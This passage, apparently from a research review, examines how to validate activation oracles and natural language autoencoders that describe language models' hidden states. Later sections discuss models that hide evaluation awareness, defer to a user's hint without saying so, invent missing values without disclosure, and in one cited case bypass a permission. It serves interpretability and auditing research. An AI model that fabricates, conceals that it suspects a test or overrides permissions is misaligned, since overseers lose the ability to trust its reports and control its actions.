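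The method rescales every vector to a standard length before the NLA receives it, which may encourage such false positives because a tiny difference arrives at the same size as a large one. If fine-tuning barely changed the hidden state at some position, the difference is mostly noise, but the verbalizer still has to write a fluent description of it and may default to the words it produces most often. Subtracting the states of two copies trained on unrelated material and having the verbalizer describe the result would give a baseline rate for each word.

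The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, among tokens that are the same in every conversation. Fine-tuning had changed the hidden states there before the target received any request. This complicates controls that use an unrelated task, such as the arithmetic questions in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. If fine-tuning put a concept into a target, traces of it may be present even during arithmetic, and an oracle that names the concept there could be right. A safer control would be to give the same arithmetic question to a copy that was never trained on the concept.

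Activation oracles can also read the differences between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They then asked each model and its original for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the differences at the first ten tokens. An automated auditor used ten of the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It averaged about 2 out of 5, about the same as an existing method for comparing models. A score of 2 means the auditor named the general subject but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Nothing in the request concerns finance or medicine, so the subject must have come from the change in weights or from the auditor's own questioning of the two models, which was possible in some runs.

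The difference obtained by subtraction contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including tone, format and subject matter, not just a single fact. That suits an auditor who wants to know what a round of training did. To test whether a verbalizer can read one particular fact, it is better to compare two copies of the model that differ only in that fact.

### Does the verbalizer still fit?

*Verbalizing Activation Differences* also proposes a way to measure how far fine-tuning has moved the target from the model that the verbalizer learned to read. The activation shift is

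MSE(h_fine-tuned, h_original) / σ²,

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two states after rescaling, and σ² is the typical spread of the original model's states across neutral prompts. A value of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing at that position. A value of 1 means that it moved the state about as far as a change of prompt typically would.

The NLAs mostly remained usable on lightly fine-tuned models. Their reconstructions became noticeably worse only on the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. That base model also had the lowest rate of recovered words across all positions in the three-word experiment. A poorer fit may partly explain the low rate, although the four models differ in many other ways.

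Results are easier to interpret when the target model has only been lightly fine-tuned. One of the other models in the comparison, a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens. If a verbalizer's output shows no sign of the information in a model changed this much, researchers should check how well the verbalizer reconstructs the model's ordinary hidden states before concluding that the model lacks the information.

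### Knowledge that both models share

Changing the target's weights is most useful when the verbalizer could otherwise answer from its own knowledge. In Jakkli and colleagues' test on censored topics, for example, the oracle and its target had probably learned the same facts, and the oracle's answers sometimes revealed more without a hidden state than with one.

That result has at least two explanations. The hidden states may have interfered with the oracle's answer to a question it could answer alone. Or they may have carried the target's tendency to avoid the subject, which the oracle then reproduced. In the second case, the oracle's answers would have become less informative because it read something real from the target. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the target and the oracle knew the same facts.

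Li and colleagues suggest two ways to find knowledge that only the target has, rather than inventing it. One uses models with different training cut-off dates, so that the target knows about events too recent for the verbalizer. The other collects questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's hidden state, it probably read the answer from that state. Knowledge found in these ways may be better integrated into the model than facts learned from a few hundred synthetic biographies. But models with different cut-off dates may differ in many other ways, and a verbalizer may be poorly suited to a target with a different training history.

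Invented facts offer more control in tests of censorship. An experimenter could write two accounts of a fictional protest, one with 12 deaths and the other with 300, train a copy of the target on each, and then train both copies to refuse questions about the protest. The verbalizer, trained on neither account, would read each copy's hidden states while that copy refuses the same question. To pass, it would have to report 12 deaths for one copy and 300 for the other. General knowledge about protests, or about what governments tend to conceal, could not help it tell the two copies apart.

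## Checking that the edit changed the model's internal state

The experimenter controls the text of a counterfactual pair, but the verbalizer describes a hidden state. The answer key y(a) is therefore correct only if the target model encoded the attribute and carried it to the reading position in a usable form.

In the pair "I spent all day marking essays / milking cows. What should I cook tonight?", the edit changes the user's job. A verbalizer reading the hidden state at "tonight" might describe both users as tired people who want a simple dinner. The key holds "teacher" and "farmer", so both descriptions count as wrong. But the user's job matters little to the choice of recipe, and the state at "tonight" may represent only a tired person who wants dinner. If so, both descriptions are true. The two vectors differ, but the difference may be too slight for the target to use.

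Suppose the target registers the attribute in a fraction ρ of pairs. A perfect verbalizer passes those pairs and fails the rest, because the attribute isn't in the target's hidden state to be decoded. A pair accuracy of 60 per cent could therefore come from a perfect verbalizer with ρ = 0.6 or a mediocre one with ρ = 1. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to examine the target without the verbalizer. There are four common ways to do this.

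### Comparing the target's outputs

The easiest check is to have the target continue each text several times and see whether its output changes with the attribute. If it does, the target had represented the attribute by the time it answered. This doesn't show that the information was present at the position the decoder reads, since the target can attend directly to "milking cows" while generating its reply.

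Asking the target a follow-up question about the user's job has a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine cues it had not combined earlier. This check also relies on the model to answer honestly.

An unchanged output is ambiguous too, because the target may represent information without using it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a possible example. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or an essay writer's native language, after removing documents that gave the answer away. They then gave the same model NLA descriptions of its own hidden states in place of the document. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Either the hidden states contained conclusions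 that the model did not report when asked, or the NLA's verbalizer drew those conclusions itself.

One response is to keep only the pairs on which the target behaves as expected. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that locate attributes inside a model, mostly restricts its tests to facts that the target gets right. In tests of verbalizers, however, this filter removes the target's mistakes, which are the cases that best distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's computed state from one that recovers the input text and reasons correctly from it. Reporting pair accuracy both before and after filtering avoids hiding these mistakes.

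### Training a probe

A linear probe can test whether h, the hidden state at the reading position, contains the edited attribute. The experimenter fits weights w and a constant b to example hidden states, and the probe predicts one member of the pair when w · h + b is positive and the other when it is negative. If the probe works on contexts it was not trained on, the attribute is present in an easily extracted form, so a verbalizer that misses it has failed.

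The new contexts are essential. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a linear classifier trained on only 20 examples can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The probe also has to be simple. An arbitrarily powerful classifier could succeed on every pair, even in an untrained model, because it could recover the input from the hidden state.

A successful probe may have detected only the words "essays" and "cows" rather than the users' jobs. Testing it on users who correct homework or drive a tractor would help rule this out, though the probe could still pick up general associations with schools and farms. A probe's success also doesn't show that the target uses the information. If a linear probe fails, the target may still represent the attribute in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

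### Swapping hidden states between runs

An interchange intervention tests whether the target uses the information in a hidden state. The experimenter runs the target on one input, replaces a hidden state with the state from another input, and lets the run continue. Suppose one input is "Anna's train to Madrid leaves at noon. She is travelling to the country of" and the other has "Berlin" in place of "Madrid". If replacing the state at "noon" in the Madrid run with the one from the Berlin run changes the output from "Spain" to "Germany", the state at "noon" carried information about the destination that the target used.

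Huang and colleagues require more than this. Their method replaces only a feature F, which is a part of the state that supposedly encodes one attribute. In their example, the target processes "Paris is in the continent of", and F takes the value it would have in "Tokyo is a large city". The output should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French". Two scores measure this:

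- Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other entity's value.
- Isolate is the share of cases in which the other attributes keep their original values.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Isolate scores. A method that replaces everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo could score 1 on Cause and 0 on Isolate, for an overall score of 0.5.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark, tested methods for changing only a city's country in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Swapping the whole vector gave an accuracy of around 50 per cent or less. Distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions to swap, was highly accurate in the middle layers. But some attributes may be impossible to separate completely. For example, a city's country determines its continent. Huang and colleagues treat failures to separate attributes as evidence about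 how the model organizes its knowledge.

A whole-state swap is more informative within a counterfactual pair because the two texts share the same context, but it still transfers everything that changes with the edit. The experimenter can check that the swap leaves unrelated facts intact by ending the text with "The train leaves at", which the model should still complete with "noon".

A swap that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the state at "noon" may contain the destination even if the target takes it from the untouched state at "Madrid". Swapping the states at every position from the edited word onwards would not solve this, because it recreates the second run and so always produces the second output. Swaps at the last token in a late layer are also uninformative, since they mostly transfer an answer the target has already computed. Even a convincing swap shows only that the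 target uses the state, and the verbalizer may be reading a different part of it.

### Finding other inputs with nearly the same state

The remaining check starts from a hidden state and looks for inputs that would produce something close to it. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, define a distribution over inputs x for a given state ẑ,

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ) / ε),

where z(x) is the state that x produces, d is a distance, k is a function that falls as the distance grows, and ε sets how close counts as close. For the state from "John is a doctor", likely samples include "Mary is a doctor" but not "John hates apples". This suggests that the state encodes the profession and not the name.

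The feature consistency rate is the average probability that a sampled input has the same attribute value as the original. Suppose inputs sampled around the "milking cows" state in the persona pair include as many teachers as farmers. The state at "tonight" would then barely distinguish the two jobs, and a description that mentions only dinner would be accurate.

Random sentences almost never produce a state near a given one, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to propose inputs. Running the target model on each proposal shows how close its state is to the given one. In a test on GPT-2 small, an average of 3.5 per cent of proposals fell outside the permitted distance, compared with 10.2 per cent for an earlier method. Luo and colleagues also used their generator to trace at which layers information arrives when Gemma 2 2B translates words from examples. Attention outputs began to identify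 the task, such as English to French, at around layer 13, and the word to translate only from around layer 16. If a verbalizer reading attention outputs at layer 14 names the task but not the word, the omission may therefore not be an error.

The generator needs training on a particular kind of input, such as sentences from one template. It works reliably only up to tens of tokens, so it can't handle a long conversation with a teacher.

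Luo and colleagues argue from the continuity of the later layers that nearby states are equivalent for the rest of the network. Continuity guarantees this only for small enough distances, and a later layer may amplify a small difference. Denamganaï's one-claim rewrites barely moved the reconstructed vector, so an important attribute may account for very little of a state. Before concluding that the target is insensitive to an attribute, the experimenter should make ε, the distance within which states count as equivalent, smaller than the distance between the two members' states.

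### A user's hint that flips the answer

Jakkli and colleagues chose pairs that would pass the output check. They collected about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer when the user expressed a preference (the hint). The prompts came from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. The test used 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. The target model consistently answered A without the hint and B with it, and it defended B in its written reasoning without mentioning the user's preference. They asked an activation oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

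The oracle was scored by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt with a hint than to one without, where chance is 0.5. Its scores showed little signal at most positions and reached 0.60 with the assistant's whole turn. On the tokens just before the response, it scored 0.55 at predicting whether the target would answer A or B.

With 10 prompts of each kind, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle could be fairly good or no better than chance. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data and warn that it may have memorized that data. Its higher score therefore doesn't establish that the oracle missed something it could have read.

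Every hinted prompt led to B and every other prompt to A, so an oracle or probe could separate the two groups by recovering the answer, without detecting any influence. In half of the set, the hint should instead change the answer from B to A. The changed answer also shows only that the hint affected the target. The hint may have made B seem better supported without the target representing that it was deferring to the user, and then a "no" from the oracle would accurately describe the target's state.

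Bauer and colleagues replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that near-chance results of this kind are largely an artefact of scoring. On a sycophancy task in AObench, the original oracle answered "No" by default, which kept its accuracy at 0.50. When they scored it by the difference between its preferences for "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83.

Both tasks draw on Scruples and use hidden states from the target's response, but the comparison goes no further than that. AObench's experiments use Qwen3-8B, a smaller target with a different oracle. And Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC, so scoring by accuracy cannot explain their 0.60. The default "No" could still have lowered it if they calculated the AUC from the oracle's final yes-or-no answers. In that case,

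AUC = (share of hinted prompts with "Yes" + share of other prompts with "No") / 2,

and an oracle that always answers "No" scores 0.5. Bauer and colleagues show that accuracy can hide a signal on their own task, which is a good reason to record the oracle's preferences as well as its answers. Whether the earlier oracle had a hidden signal of this kind remains unknown. A high AUC would not show where the signal comes from either, since the oracle might have recovered the user's hint from the hidden states.

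### Influence and fabrication

Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which the hint is always present. Qwen3-8B receives 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They keep the cases where Qwen gets the last question wrong, then ask that question again without the square to check whether the hint influenced the answer. It did if Qwen now answers correctly, and did not if Qwen gives the same wrong answer. Qwen answers five times in each condition, and an item counts only if at least four answers agree.

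This gave 438 items of each type, matched for difficulty. An NLA describes the hidden state at the last square, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimates from the description whether the hint influenced Qwen. Text inversion helps little here because every prompt contains the same kind of misleading hint and ends in a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to ask whether the squares marked correct options, which anyone can determine from the text.

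Scores improved in the first 100 steps of NLA training and then stopped improving. Several changes that improved most of the other evaluations, such as reading many layers at once, didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden state may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint. The reading position may also be too early, because at the square Qwen has not yet processed any options that follow and may not have settled on an answer.

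Their fabrication test concerns values that the target model, Qwen, has invented. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that are impossible because required information is missing, and kept those in which Qwen reliably invented the missing value without disclosing it. The NLA then described Qwen's hidden states around the invented value, and a judge checked the descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the value as untrue, such as a mention of "mock license records".

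On transcripts without any fabrication, the judge flagged about 1 per cent of descriptions, so the NLA does not report fabrication indiscriminately. Averaging the hidden states over more of the invented passage made detection more likely, until the averaging window extended past the passage. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use the test to compare NLAs.

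The test also can't determine whether Qwen knew the value was false. The context shows that the information was never found, so a verbalizer that recovered enough of the context could infer the fabrication even if Qwen did not. And a description that doesn't mention fabrication may be right if Qwen filled in a plausible value without registering that it was false.

### Beliefs that nobody can observe

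For some attributes, no version of the key is available. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that someone is testing it, is an important example because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for this belief, but a model might hold it without stating it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by changing conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker. They measured awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by taking 50 random tokens from each response and having a grader read the NLA's descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them 97 per cent of the time.

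Their first manipulation compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

In the second manipulation, steering, the researchers subtracted the hidden states for a control prompt from those for a matched prompt that announced a test, then added the difference to the model's states at every layer while it ran. On all six evaluations they ran, measured awareness rose when they added this vector and fell when they subtracted it. Steering holds the prompt constant, but it also puts the idea of testing directly into the states that the NLA decodes, so that idea could appear in the NLA's output whether or not the model's belief had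 changed.

For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just synthesized a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on the rewritten prompts in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

These manipulations can only support a claim about direction. The researchers assume that the model believes less strongly that it is being tested when the prompt is realistic, and check that measured awareness is lower too. Any measure that rises with the belief would pass, even if it greatly exaggerates the belief or misses most of it. The check also cannot mark a single pair right or wrong. If Opus still suspects a test after the rewrite, a description that mentions one is correct, even though the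 edit should have removed the suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that a measure that responds to artificial-looking prompts would also move in the right direction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a measured awareness of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. The number depends heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions being tested. If each description had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false mention, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware, and at 1 per cent, about 39 per cent would. The measure can also be too low. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than were flagged using the model's own statements, partly because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

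### A model trained to mark its suspicions

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Daniel Donnelly and colleagues try to label each response by whether the model recognized a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put the sign § in a response whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep the subject out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of § in a response serves as the label.

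How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, it appeared in 14.8 per cent of responses when the prompt identified the model as a member of this family. Telling the model that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 62.1 per cent, and telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.2 per cent.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from hidden states that came before it. They built every method on the original Qwen model, so that none had learned what § means. The best results came from the point just before the model starts its reasoning, and the table gives the median AUC over four benchmarks there:

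| Method | Versions tried | Best median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian Lens estimates which words a hidden state promotes. All three figures are probably somewhat too high, since each is the best of many versions. An unmodified copy of Qwen used in place of the oracle reached 0.580 with the same choice of versions, so training the oracle added little. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, which makes the methods' scores there hard to interpret.

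This result conflicts with the NLA results less than it seems to. Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA, and they required a correct ranking of individual prompts, which is much harder to get than a difference between group averages. A measure can be reliably higher on average for evaluations than for ordinary conversations and still be nearly useless for judging a single conversation.

The sign is also an imperfect label for whether the model is aware of being tested. Its use followed the cues that make the original Qwen remark on a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, but not the cues that make it suspect someone's intentions. On tasks that required tools, the sign remained rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so its absence there doesn't show that the model was unaware. A method that correctly detected suspicion of a trap, the kind of awareness safety researchers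 worry about most, could therefore score badly against this label.

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai et al., June 2026) had no such label and found much less evaluation awareness. Bai and coauthors gave Qwen2.5 7B 200 samples from each of three benchmarks. When asked directly, the model often classed the interaction as an evaluation, but their activation oracle and a released NLA detected awareness in under 5 per cent of cases. The oracle for Qwen3 8B reported more awareness than the model itself did, while the one for Gemma 2 9B reported less.

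Bai notes that the model was smaller than the one in the NLA paper. A 7-billion-parameter model may seldom suspect a test until someone asks. If so, the low figures are accurate and the question created the awareness. Equally, the model may have suspected a test before the question and the verbalizers missed it. Without a manipulation that should raise or lower its belief that it is being tested, the data don't favour either explanation.

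When an oracle reports a test, it may be describing its own prompt. One of Bai's oracles justified its answer by citing the "structured format and specific layer mention". Those were features of the oracle's prompt, which contains placeholder tokens and a layer number, not of the conversation the target had read. The released oracles did not make this mistake.

### Predicting what an edit would do

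In all these tests, the experimenter makes an edit and checks whether the description changes as it should. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead give a reader the description and ask what an edit would do to the target's behaviour. Their view is that a good explanation of a behaviour should help a reader predict it under altered conditions.

CHIVE runs a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. A language model looks for odd behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples again. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made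 it in 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

Each experiment becomes a claim that an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Results in between are left out, which is sensible because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis that the investigating model chose to test.

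A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors were also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into features with short labels. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors change the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

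Predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This held for two targets, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B, and for predictors from three companies. It also held after another model optimized the instructions for each tool overnight. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain the result.

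The predictors used the tools' outputs. For randomNum, the NLA's description included "a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. But other outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, which offset the gains. The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of true claims.

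A correct description may lack the information this task requires. The predictor is given hidden states from the original prompt only, and those states may not record how the target would respond to a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite the CHIVE result for this reason when explaining why their hint scores stopped improving. The baseline is also hard to beat, because Opus 4.8 is much more capable than either target and may be able to explain a smaller model's mistakes from the transcript.

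In the blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result doesn't settle whether the tools are valuable. Anyone who can run the target model can test an edit directly, but auditors use these tools where no such test is available. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, like a coding error or an odd turn in a short story, while a model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Auditors also pay most attention to unusually specific or surprising descriptions, which may be more informative than the average one. They often want to know what a model believed, which can matter even if knowing it doesn't help predict an edit's effect.

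Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's published safety reports claim, for example, that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it not viewed this as legitimate, which is a counterfactual prediction. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by editing the prompt or the activations. They add that most such case studies lack a comparison with a reader who saw only the transcript, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools contributed.
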